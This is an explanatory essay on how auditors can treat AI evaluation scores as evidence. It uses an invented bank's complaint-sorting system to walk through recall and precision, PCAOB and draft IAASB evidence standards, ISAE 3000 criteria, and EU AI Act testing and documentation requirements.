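# Using AI evaluation results as audit evidence

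## Audits, evaluations and the systems they examine

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that produces measured results, often a single score. Audits developed mainly in accounting and quality management, and evaluations mainly in machine-learning research, but organisations now offer auditors test scores as proof that their AI works. Much of that AI consists of AI decision systems, whose output decides, or helps decide, how an organisation handles a case, such as which team gets a complaint or which applicants get an interview. An auditor who receives a test score has to work out which claims it supports.

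### The parts of an audit

In an invented example, a bank sorts customer complaints into five categories using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to process and produce text. Bank policy requires the system to have at least 90% recall in every category, meaning that it must correctly place at least that share of the complaints that belong there. The bank tests the system on 2,000 labelled messages, and it gets 94.6% of them right. Management then claims that the system complies with the policy.

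The subject of an audit here would be the complaint-sorting system. The criteria are the requirements the auditor judges it against, in this case the 90% rule. The assertion is management's claim of compliance, which the auditor tests. Audit evidence is all the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including the score, the messages and labels behind it, the records of the test and staff's answers to the auditor's questions. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement on the assertion, which the auditor states in the report.

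The assurance framework in IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 3* (2021), from the board that sets international auditing standards, requires an engagement to have at least three separate parties. One is responsible for the subject, one examines it, and the others are the intended users of the report. The examiner cannot be the responsible party or a user. The responsible party can be one of the users, but not the only one.

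The framework also requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "The system should sort complaints accurately" would fail. "At least 90% recall in every category" comes much closer, though it doesn't specify which messages count or over what period. Different criteria produce different results for the same subject. In the IAASB's example, one organisation might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months.

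In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the subject, and the auditor examines the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor also measures the subject. The hypothetical bank ran its own test, so an auditor who checks management's claim is doing an attestation engagement.

The type of engagement determines how firmly the auditor may word the conclusion. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, which the auditor expresses as a positive opinion. Limited assurance is a lower level, and the auditor usually reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material problem. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor reports the results of specified checks and gives no opinion.

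### Who asks, who pays and who reads

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, sort audits by the relationship between the two sides. An internal audit is first-party. A customer that audits its supplier carries out a second-party audit. Certification and regulatory audits are third-party. For a reader who wants to know how far to trust a report, it helps to ask about money and audience as well. The usual pattern looks like this, with plenty of local exceptions:

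| Kind | Who asks | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board or senior management | The organisation | The board and management, rarely outsiders |
| External assurance | The organisation, or a lender, customer or regulator that wants a report | Usually the organisation | The report's intended users |
| Certification | The organisation that wants the certificate | The organisation | Customers see the certificate, seldom the full report |
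| Regulatory inspection | The regulator | The regulator, from taxes or industry fees | The regulator, and the public if it publishes |

Internal auditors are employees or contractors of the organisation they examine, but they are supposed to be independent of the people whose work they check. *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, a comparison of the profession's old and new standards, defines internal auditing as an independent and objective "assurance and advisory service", and the companion *Standards Update Mapping old to new* makes the function directly accountable to the board. Internal auditors have the best access to the system but less credibility with outsiders, who do not regard internal audits as independent and rarely see the results, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and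 Information Administration judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time, but unlikely to be enough because organisations may assess themselves too leniently.

The word "independent" has two meanings in auditing. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, reserve it for auditors who are outside the organisation and have no financial tie to it. They call an outsider with a financial tie "external". By that test, most external assurance and most certification is not independent, because the client pays the fee. The accounting profession accepts this arrangement and tries to limit the harm it can cause. IAASB allows the responsible party to hire the auditor, but its list of threats to independence includes audit staff believing that their pay and careers depend on keeping a client. Readers who see the phrase "independent audit" should probably check which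 meaning applies.

### How loosely AI researchers use the word "audit"

In AI research, the term "audit" covers much that does not fit in that table. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with the people around them and with other systems. Two reviewers voted on each document's title and abstract, and a third joined the discussion when they disagreed.

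The 58 documents contained more than 28 distinct approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, simulations, mobile apps and plug-ins. They aimed to assess 33 different qualities in total, about seven per document, though one document listed 18. Technical performance was the most common quality (69.0% of documents), followed by transparency (56.9%) and accountability (48.3%). At least ten kinds of people took part in the audits. Only 44.8% of the documents called any of them an "auditor", usually without saying whether that person worked inside the organisation or what qualifications the job required. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the documents. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method rather than applying an existing one.

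Davis and colleagues conclude that this work looks more like evaluation than formal auditing. That seems right for the documents they read, but their search was limited. They searched academic databases in November 2024, excluded standards from ISO and the engineering body IEEE, and looked only at audits that go beyond the model. They would also have missed most commercial audit reports, which clients often keep private. The figures therefore reflect how researchers use the word "audit", and the practice of audit firms could be closer to formal auditing.

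However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the companies that build the most capable models, also finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria for such systems. Because audits vary, NTIA concluded that nobody can compare or believe their results unless auditors disclose their scope and method.

### The parts of an evaluation

In an evaluation, the evaluator gives the system test items, which are individual questions or cases. For the invented bank, each item is one customer message. Each item has a reference label, the answer that counts as correct, which here is one of the five categories. A scorer, which may be code, a person or another AI model, compares the system's output with the label and gives a mark. A metric then turns the marks into a number, such as the share of correct answers.

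The scorer for a complaint sorter can be a few lines of code that check whether two category names match. Free-text answers are harder to score, so evaluators often have a second language model do it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to check these automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. The paper is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also distinguishes an item from a trial, which is one attempt at an item. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The protocol is the full set of choices about items, instructions to the model, settings and scoring. The logs record the inputs and outputs.

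The word "benchmark" also causes confusion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and notes that others call the same thing a "benchmark". More commonly, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Accountants use the word differently. IAASB defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate" a subject. An engineer and an auditor can therefore agree that a system "met the benchmark" when the engineer means a test and the auditor means a requirement.

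### Recall and precision

The share of correct answers is the simplest metric, but it is often the wrong one. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them are qualified, and the employer uses AI to pick out the qualified applicants.

| | System flags the applicant | System does not flag the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 80 | 20 |
| Not qualified | 40 | 860 |

In a hypothetical test, a system screens 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are qualified. It flags 120 people, 80 of whom are qualified. Recall, the share of true cases that the system catches, is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 80 / (80 + 40), or about 67%. The share of correct answers is (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%, but it is high mainly because the system correctly left 860 unqualified people unflagged, and a system that flagged nobody would still score 90%.

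Which metric matters depends on the purpose. In an example from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an employer worried about missing strong candidates would prioritize recall, while one who wants to filter out weak candidates would prioritize precision. Raising one usually lowers the other. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, an employer who flags all 1,000 gets perfect recall but 10% precision.

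With five categories, the evaluator draws up one such table per category, comparing that category with the other four, and calculates recall from each table. A misclassified complaint lowers recall in the category where it belonged and precision in the category where it was placed. The invented bank's policy sets a minimum only for recall, so the bank could comply even if one of its teams spent much of the day on complaints meant for other teams.

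### Comparing models and judging a system

People mostly build benchmarks to compare models, and what makes a benchmark good for that purpose can be irrelevant to an auditor. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about "saturated" tests, on which the leading models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them. Saturation makes a test useless for ranking those models, but it may not matter in an audit, because the auditor wants to know whether one system meets a stated threshold, regardless of whether others also meet it.

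Comparisons of models often give every model the same instructions, so that differences in the scores come from the models. But an auditor needs results for the instructions the bank actually uses, on the kind of message its customers send. A benchmark score also applies to one version of a model, whereas an audit usually covers a period, and IAASB limits conclusions about a process to the period the engagement covered. If the bank's supplier replaces the model halfway through the year, the old score applies to a system that handled only half of the year's complaints.

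The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and are most useful when time, expertise or money is short. Its later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but someone still has to supply the requirement and decide whether the results meet it.

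Davis and colleagues describe a scheme by Mökander and colleagues that divides an audit of generative AI into a model audit, an application audit and a governance audit. For the invented bank, the model is the supplier's product, which many other firms may also use. The deployed system is that model together with the bank's instructions to it, the software that feeds it messages and the staff who can overrule it. The organisation's controls are its arrangements for keeping the system in order, such as who approves a change of model and who checks a sample of sorted complaints each month.

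Evidence about the model, the system or the bank's controls is only weak evidence about the other two. A very good model will sort messages badly if the bank's software cuts off long ones before the model receives them. A bank with sensible controls can still have a poor system, at least until the controls catch the fault. Yet many of the documents reviewed by Davis and colleagues treated a model's score as the performance of the whole system. For example, one study they discuss claimed to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity (also called recall). They also cite an earlier survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. NTIA would have auditors start with the system instead, by asking whether it is fit for purpose in its "intended, likely, or actual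 deployment context".

### What the headline score supports

An auditor given only the invented bank's 94.6% could conclude that the system's output matched the reference label for 1,892 of the 2,000 messages and differed for 108. After checking the arithmetic, the auditor could report that much as a finding under agreed-upon procedures.

If each message belongs to exactly one category, the overall share of correct answers is the average of the five recall figures, weighted by the number of messages in each category. At least one category must therefore have recall of 94.6% or better, but the overall figure does not guarantee that the other four do. With the same overall figure, all five categories would pass comfortably if the 108 errors were spread in proportion to category size, while a small category could fail badly if it contained most of the errors.

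So the auditor could not give a positive opinion that the bank complies with its policy, or report a breach, because the bank's rule applies to each category and its score covers only the total. The breakdown by category is the first thing to ask for. Providing it would take the bank almost no extra work, since someone has already marked all 2,000 messages to get the total and each message is labelled with its category. Even with those figures, other doubts would remain, such as whether the labels were correct and whether the test messages resembled ordinary complaints.

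## What auditing standards require of evidence

Financial auditors routinely rely on their clients' own figures, and their standards set out when they may. The main US rules are in *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard binds auditors only when they audit financial statements and the controls behind them. It applies to AI evaluations only by analogy, unless the people who set up an engagement adopt it.

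An AI system can still fall within the scope of a financial audit. If a bank uses one to estimate the loan losses in its accounts, the auditor needs evidence about those estimates, and a test of the system may supply some of it. The invented bank's complaint sorter doesn't produce figures for the accounts, so an auditor who applied the US standard to it would be using the standard's method outside a financial audit.

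The PCAOB defines audit evidence broadly and expressly includes information that contradicts management. At the invented bank, the evidence would include the 108 errors and any earlier test with poor results, as well as the 94.6% figure that management presents.

### Sufficiency

Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. Under the US standard, the auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises, and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves. An evaluation report therefore has to state what the system decides and the consequences of its mistakes, as well as the number of test items. Two thousand test messages could be plenty for a sorting system if staff correct its errors within the hour, but too few if its errors make customers miss a legal deadline. A sample-size calculation then gives the number of items needed in each category.

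PCAOB states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. Suppose a second hypothetical sorter receives 200 complaints about cards and places 170 of them correctly, so its true recall for that category is 85%. The person who writes the reference labels sees the system's answer first and wrongly accepts 15 of its 30 mistakes. The labels now show only 185 of these messages as card complaints, so the measured recall is 170 out of 185, or 91.9%. With 2,000 complaints and the same error rates, it would be 1,700 out of 1,850, which is also 91.9%. The larger test would look more convincing but would overstate recall by the same amount. To find the fault, the auditor needs a different type of evidence, such as fresh labels from someone who has not seen the system's output.

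Evaluators can easily make this mistake because extra test items are so easy to produce. A language model can write thousands of synthetic complaints in an afternoon, but if they are all polite and each describe only one problem, the ten-thousandth adds almost no evidence beyond what the first hundred provided.

How the tester chose the items also matters. An auditor can examine every item in a population, select specific items or draw a sample. The US standard allows auditors to select items that look suspicious or have a history of error, but they cannot project those results to the whole population. Evaluators often build test sets this way, from hard cases and past failures. These sets help find faults, but their scores are a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary complaints. Testing the whole population makes sense when the auditor can automate the procedure. For a complaint sorter,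 though, labelling is usually the expensive part, and it still needs people.

### Relevance

Appropriateness is the quality of evidence. To be appropriate, evidence must be relevant and reliable. Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the assertion. According to the PCAOB, relevance depends on the design and timing of the audit procedure and the level of detail in the information.

Part of designing a procedure is deciding whether it tests for overstatement or understatement. An accountant who suspects that a company has left debts out of its ledger starts from suppliers' invoices, because the ledger won't show what is missing. Similarly, an auditor can test precision by reading one team's queue for complaints that do not belong there, but testing recall means finding complaints that should have reached the team and went to other queues. To test the invented bank's 90% rule,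 the auditor has to start from all incoming messages, using labels that people assigned without regard to where the system sent them.

A score applies only to the version of the system that the bank tested. The evaluation report should therefore give the date of every run and the versions of the model, instructions and software, so that the auditor can match them to the audit period.

The third factor is the "level of disaggregation or detail" that the auditor needs to achieve the objective of the procedure. The invented bank's 94.6% is not detailed enough, because the bank's rule applies to each category. More evaluation reports would probably fail on this factor than on any other, since a single headline score is so common. The factor also limits the detail an auditor can reasonably demand. The bank's policy doesn't require results by branch or by the customer's age, though a law against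 discrimination might.

### Reliability

The reliability of evidence depends on where it comes from and how the auditor gets it, and the PCAOB gives general rules for judging it. Information from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than information that comes only from inside the company. The company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information are effective. Original documents are more reliable than copies or digital conversions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion.

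For an evaluation, the log that the testing software wrote during the run is the closest equivalent to an original document. A spreadsheet exported from the log is a conversion, and a slide showing one percentage is several steps further from the original. The auditor would also want to know who could change the labels or the scorer, and whether anyone did so after seeing the first results.

Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. At the invented bank, the auditor's least direct option is to accept the results file. The auditor could instead watch the team run the test, though the PCAOB cautions that observation covers only one point in time and that people may work differently when watched. The most direct option is to choose new messages, have them labelled and run them through the live system.

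These general rules can conflict. An auditor who labels 200 messages without understanding the bank's products may produce worse evidence than the experienced complaint handlers who labelled the bank's 2,000. The auditor could instead hire complaint handlers from outside the bank, who would be both knowledgeable and independent.

Under the US standard, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works from asking company staff alone, including the engineers. Evidence from a third party also needs care if it comes with restrictions or disclaimers. For example, if a model supplier's test report disclaims any suitability for sorting complaints, the auditor would have to consider how much that weakens the report as evidence about the bank's sorter.

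### Information that the company produced

An evaluation report from the bank's own team is information produced by the company. PCAOB standards therefore require the auditor to test the report's accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. The auditor must also evaluate whether the report is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

To test accuracy, the auditor could pick messages from the results file, trace each one back to the original complaint, and check the text, the label, the system's output and the mark. Recalculation, a check of the arithmetic, would confirm that 1,892 divided by 2,000 is 94.6%. This is much easier but proves much less, because the score is still wrong if the marks are wrong.

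Completeness is harder to check, because the auditor is looking for things that are not in the file. Suppose the bank's team had drawn 2,150 messages and dropped 150 as too ambiguous to label. If the system had got all 150 wrong, its score on the full set would have been 1,892 out of 2,150, or 88.0%. The file of 2,000 rows would not show that messages had been dropped, or whether the team ran the test four times and kept the best result. The auditor needs a record from before the selection, such as the original list of sampled messages. The model supplier's usage records can also help, because they come from outside the bank and show how many requests the team sent.

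The alternative is to test the controls. If the bank's software records every run automatically and nobody on the team can delete one, the auditor can test those controls and check fewer individual files. This seems worth the effort mainly for organisations that run the same evaluation often.

When a company gives the auditor electronic information that it received from others, the PCAOB requires the auditor to understand the source and how the company received, kept and processed the information. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over it. The board had items such as cash receipts and purchase orders in mind, but a supplier's benchmark report reaches an auditor in much the same way. If the company forwards only four pages of a forty-page report, the auditor should ask for the rest.

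When two sources disagree, the auditor has to do the work needed to resolve the disagreement. If the invented bank's test shows few errors but its teams reroute large numbers of complaints every week, the auditor cannot simply accept the test result.

### The evaluation team as a company's specialist

Auditors often depend on experts whom the client employs or contracts, such as the engineers who estimate an oil company's reserves. An appendix to the PCAOB's standard explains how to use their work. The appendix excludes specialists in information technology, so it would probably not cover an AI evaluation team even in a financial audit, but it is still a good model for relying on such a team's work.

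The auditor first assesses the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability by looking at professional licences, experience with the type of work and reputation in the field. AI evaluators have no generally recognised licence, so experience and reputation have to count for more. The relevant experience is also quite narrow. For example, someone who has spent years ranking language models on public benchmarks may never have written a labelling guide for bank complaints.

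The auditor also asks whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgements through employment, money, ownership or family ties. An in-house team is plainly not independent, but the auditor may still be able to use its work. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the company has more influence over the specialist, when the specialist is less skilled, and when the work is more important to the conclusion. For example, the auditor needs to do much more checking if the team reports to the manager who launched the sorter and its bonuses depend on the sorter's success than if it reports to the head of risk.

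The auditor then examines the data, assumptions and methods behind the work. The auditor tests the company's own data for accuracy and completeness, and outside data for relevance and reliability. Assumptions are easier to miss because evaluators often leave them unstated. The invented bank's team, for example, has assumed that its 2,000 messages resemble ordinary complaints and that each message has exactly one right category. The auditor can compare such assumptions with past experience and with what other specialists in the field accept. The auditor also checks whether the methods are appropriate under the accounting rules. The equivalent at the bank is checking whether the scorer and the metric fit the 90% rule.

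If a specialist's findings contradict management's claim or come with heavy disclaimers, the auditor ordinarily does more work. An auditor who lacks the skill to judge the specialist's work may need another specialist to review it.

### Matching evidence tests to evaluation records

The following table applies these tests to the invented bank. The auditor still has to check any record that exists, but often has nothing to check without one.

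| Evidence test | Evaluation record that would help to meet it |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency for the risk | A note of what the system decides and what errors cost, with the number of test messages per category and the number of runs |
| Relevance: design | A test plan that links each metric to a requirement and explains how the team drew messages from all incoming complaints |
| Relevance: timing | The date of each run, the versions of the model, instructions and software, and a list of changes during the audit period |
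| Relevance: disaggregation | A table of reference labels against system outputs for all five categories |
| Reliability: source | The names, employers and reporting lines of the people who designed, labelled and scored the test |
| Reliability: controls | Records of who could open or change the test set, labels and scorer, and who approved each change |
| Reliability: original documents | The unedited logs, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |
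| Reliability: direct evidence | The auditor's own messages, labels and logs from a fresh run |
| Accuracy of company information | One row per message, with an identifier that leads back to the original complaint |
| Completeness of company information | The original list of sampled messages, the reasons for each exclusion, and a register of every run, including abandoned ones |
| External information | The supplier's full report, preferably straight from the supplier, with its stated limits |
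| Specialist's work | The evaluators' qualifications, the labelling guide, a list of assumptions with support for each, and the scorer's code |

### The proposed international revisions

Many countries outside the United States base their financial audits on the IAASB's International Standards on Auditing, or ISAs. The board is now revising three of them: ISA 330, on how auditors respond to risks; ISA 500, on evidence; and ISA 520, on analytical procedures, which compare a company's figures with what the auditor expects based on other data. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) invites comments on the drafts until 15 December 2026.

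The drafts are not yet binding. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the standards would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval. On that timetable, they would first apply to audits of periods beginning in mid-2029 or later.

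Under the ISA 500 draft's new definition, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. AUASB (2026) described this as an "input-output model" in papers for its March meeting. The bank's results file would be an input, and it would become evidence once the auditor had, for example, traced a sample of rows to the original complaints. The draft definition is stricter than the US one and would make it harder for a company to call its own evaluation report "audit evidence" before any auditor has looked at it.

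The draft would also require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas the current standard requires them only to consider these. Relevance depends on the purpose of the procedure. A file may be relevant to whether the bank tested its sorter but not to whether each category passed. AUASB lists five attributes of reliability in the draft: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor judges which of them matter for the procedure's purpose. In an evaluation, authenticity would mean that the logs are genuine, and absence of bias would include not choosing messages because they were easy. Credibility would depend largely on who did the work.

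For information from the company itself, the draft keeps the existing focus on accuracy and completeness and extends it to information that the company obtained elsewhere and then processed into its own systems. The auditor would have to test the relevant controls or perform other procedures, which is close to the US duty. The March papers also describe a stronger requirement to understand how management used an expert's work. This would be useful in the invented bank's case, because management turned the overall score measured by its evaluation team into a claim about every category.

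Some of this is still in dispute. *Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, from Canada's standard-setter, the AASB, lists the treatment of accuracy and completeness among the issues the board debated, along with whether ISA 500 needs its own documentation requirement. The IAASB's draft does not include one. *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), a consultation document from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, lists clearer judgements about evidence as a likely benefit and extra work as a likely drawback, with a proportionately greater burden on small firms.

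The ISA 330 draft is more controversial. Auditors currently have to perform substantive procedures, which check the figures themselves for errors, on every material item whatever the risk. The draft would drop that rule and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone, but only when the risk is not significant and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. AUASB staff objected in March that risk assessments can be imperfect and controls can fail, and noted that the US rules require substantive testing for material assertions even at low risk.

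The AI equivalent would be to check who approved changes to the sorter without ever testing the sorter. That seems unwise, because an approval form contains no information about recall. A monthly check of sorted complaints would be better, as long as it starts from all incoming messages and reports results by category.

AUASB notes that the same draft includes explanatory material on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. Auditors can often test an automated control only once or a few times, because ordinary software treats the same input in the same way. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so one correct answer is weaker evidence that the next will be correct. The draft would also require auditors not to favour evidence that supports management or exclude evidence that contradicts it.

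Under the ISA 520 draft, an auditor who uses an analytical procedure to detect errors needs a precise expectation and a threshold below which differences need no investigation. The threshold could not exceed performance materiality, an amount that auditors set to stop small undetected errors from adding up to a large one. AUASB staff wanted further guidance that auditors should not raise the threshold after they find differences, and should use a lower one for figures in a breakdown. Both points apply well to AI tests, where people can be tempted to adjust the pass mark after seeing the results. The procedure itself is less useful because errors can cancel out. An auditor could predict the bank's monthly total for each category from the years when staff sorted complaints by hand, but a total can look right even if some complaints were wrongly included and a similar number wrongly left out.

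The drafts contain no separate requirements for technology, because the IAASB wants principles that will still apply as technology changes. They include guidance for auditors who use technological tools themselves. In the March version, the auditor has to evaluate a tool's output more extensively when that output is hard to trace, replicate or verify. This would apply to an auditor who asked a language model to relabel the bank's messages.

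### The American practice aid on AI

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, issued a practice aid on AI for financial auditors. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes its two parts, one on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other on auditors' own use. The institute advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, and to consider the accuracy, completeness, relevance and diversity of the data when deciding whether to rely on a system. The guidance also covers bias, weak explanations and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

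Diversity is an addition to the attributes of evidence named in the US standard and the ISA 500 draft. A test set can be accurate and complete by its own definition and still contain hardly any complaints from people who write badly or in a second language.

The practice aid is of limited help with evaluation results so far. According to Bacudo, the institute plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. The institute has also published guidance on how AI affects SOC 1 and SOC 2 engagements, in which auditors report on a service provider's controls. A bank might well receive such a report from its model supplier, but the report would be evidence about the supplier's controls, not about how well the model sorts the bank's complaints.

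### ISAE 3000 and suitable criteria

An accountant who gives assurance on the invented bank's claim would normally use ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. ISAE 3000 can cover an AI system directly rather than by analogy, and practitioners must follow it in any engagement conducted under it. Like the financial standards, it requires sufficient appropriate evidence, and limited assurance requires less work than reasonable assurance. It also requires competence in both assurance and the subject, along with ethical and quality-management rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. A specialist AI testing firm without such rules could not claim compliance, even if its work were excellent.

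The main difference is that a financial auditor usually starts with established accounting rules, while a practitioner under ISAE 3000 has to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the engagement, using the five characteristics in the board's assurance framework. Criteria that come from law, or from recognised expert bodies with a transparent process, are normally presumed suitable. The bank wrote its own 90% rule, so the practitioner would have to examine it more closely.

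Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The bank's rule is probably relevant if the users are its directors, who want to know whether complaints reach the right team. Customers might care more about how long an answer takes. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. Completeness is a bigger problem for the bank's rule because it sets no minimum for precision, and directors would probably want to know what share of each team's queue belongs to another team.

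Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The rule is not reliable until the bank specifies the period, the messages that count and what to do with a complaint that fits two categories. Without these details, two competent auditors could test the same system and disagree about whether it complies. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and the rule's neutrality would be doubtful if the bank had chosen 90% after finding that its weakest category scored 91%. To make the rule understandable, the bank would have to explain recall to readers who don't know the term.

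The users must also have access to the criteria. If the bank keeps its policy confidential, it cannot expect outsiders to learn anything from a report that says only that the system "complies with internal policy". These defects are fairly easy to fix before the test but hard to fix afterwards, when a new definition may require new messages and new labels.

### Internal audit standards

Internal auditors who follow the Institute of Internal Auditors have their own rules, the Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025. The standards apply to whatever the internal audit function examines, so they would cover an internal auditor's review of the bank's sorter. Auditors must gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information. The tests for relevance and reliability resemble those in financial auditing. Information is relevant if it fits the engagement's objectives and scope,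 and it is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly, corroborates it or takes it from a system with effective controls.

Financial auditors treat sufficiency as a matter of quantity, while internal auditors consider information sufficient when a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. An evaluation with 20,000 messages would fail the internal auditors' test if nobody had recorded the instructions to the model or kept the labels. A much smaller one could pass if another auditor could follow the records to the same conclusion. Because only the conclusion has to match, there is room for a language model to give slightly different answers on a second run. There is less room if the first run put a category at 90.5% and the second put it at 89%.

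## What AI laws and certification schemes tell auditors to check

The invented bank wrote its own 90% rule. An auditor might prefer a rule from a law or a recognised standard, because auditors can normally presume that such criteria are suitable. Some laws, such as New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act, require an audit of a decision system, and others place duties on the developers of frontier models. But the main laws and schemes for ordinary decision systems require or encourage organisations to choose metrics, run tests and keep records, and let each organisation set its own pass mark. They differ much more in who checks the results.

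### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness. The invented bank's complaint sorter would probably not be on the list, but a model that scored the bank's loan applicants would be.

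The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the central provision on performance, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Recital 74* explains that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

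"An appropriate level of accuracy" fails the IAASB's reliability test for audit criteria, because two auditors could disagree about whether a recall of 85% was appropriate. Article 9 of the Act helps by requiring providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The provider still chooses the thresholds, but an auditor can ask for a dated record showing that the provider set them before seeing the results.

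The provider also picks the metric. In the earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 job applicants, the system was right about 94% of them but found only 80% of the qualified ones. A provider that declared only the 94% would have declared an accuracy level, but it is debatable whether that is the relevant metric, and the Act has no list that would settle this. An auditor can avoid the dispute by asking for all four counts used to calculate the figure.

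The Act's most specific requirements for results by category concern groups of people. Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation, requires the provider to state the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used, as well as its overall accuracy. It has no similar rule for kinds of case, such as applications for different types of job. Providers often lack the data they need to calculate results by group. Calculating recall by ethnicity, for example, requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 extended the legal basis for processing some of this data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so providers can less easily claim that they were not allowed to check.

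The Act doesn't say how many times a provider must run a test. A provider could read "perform consistently" as requiring steady average accuracy from year to year, or as requiring the system to treat the same applicant the same way on different days. A system can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Article 15 leaves such technical questions to benchmarks and measurement methods, whose development the Commission must encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the article's legal terms to machine-learning research to help the people who write those methods and the supporting standards.

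### Test records and conformity assessment

Annex IV is more useful to an auditor than Article 15 because it calls for records that an auditor can inspect. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the documentation to describe the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", so a provider that ran four tests and filed only the best one would not comply. The signature identifies the person who answers for the report, but it does not prove that the labels in the report are correct.

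Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives detailed advice on what to keep and how in its *Technical documentation guideline*, which it wrote as part of a pilot scheme for the Act's requirements.

These duties can easily become a checklist that no longer depends on the results. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, proposes yes-or-no checks such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A system with 60% recall passes that check if the provider has documented the figure. The check is a sensible first step, but an auditor who stops there has audited only the documentation.

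Article 43 governs the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For nearly all the stand-alone uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and signs a declaration, with no outsider involved. For biometrics, such as facial recognition, the provider needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, unless it has fully applied the official European standards and chooses to assess itself. Systems inside regulated products go through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

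Where a notified body does take part, the provider applies to have it assess the technical documentation, as Bluenote Logic's *Annex VII* sets out. The notified body can see the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. This is close to reperformance, where the auditor repeats a procedure that the organisation carried out. For a hiring tool, the nearest equivalent comes later and only if a public authority decides to investigate. For credit models at banks, that authority will usually be the financial regulator.

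A customer who reads "EU AI Act compliant" on a hiring tool should therefore assume that the vendor reached that conclusion alone. An auditor can still use the declaration as a signed assertion that comes with supporting documentation.

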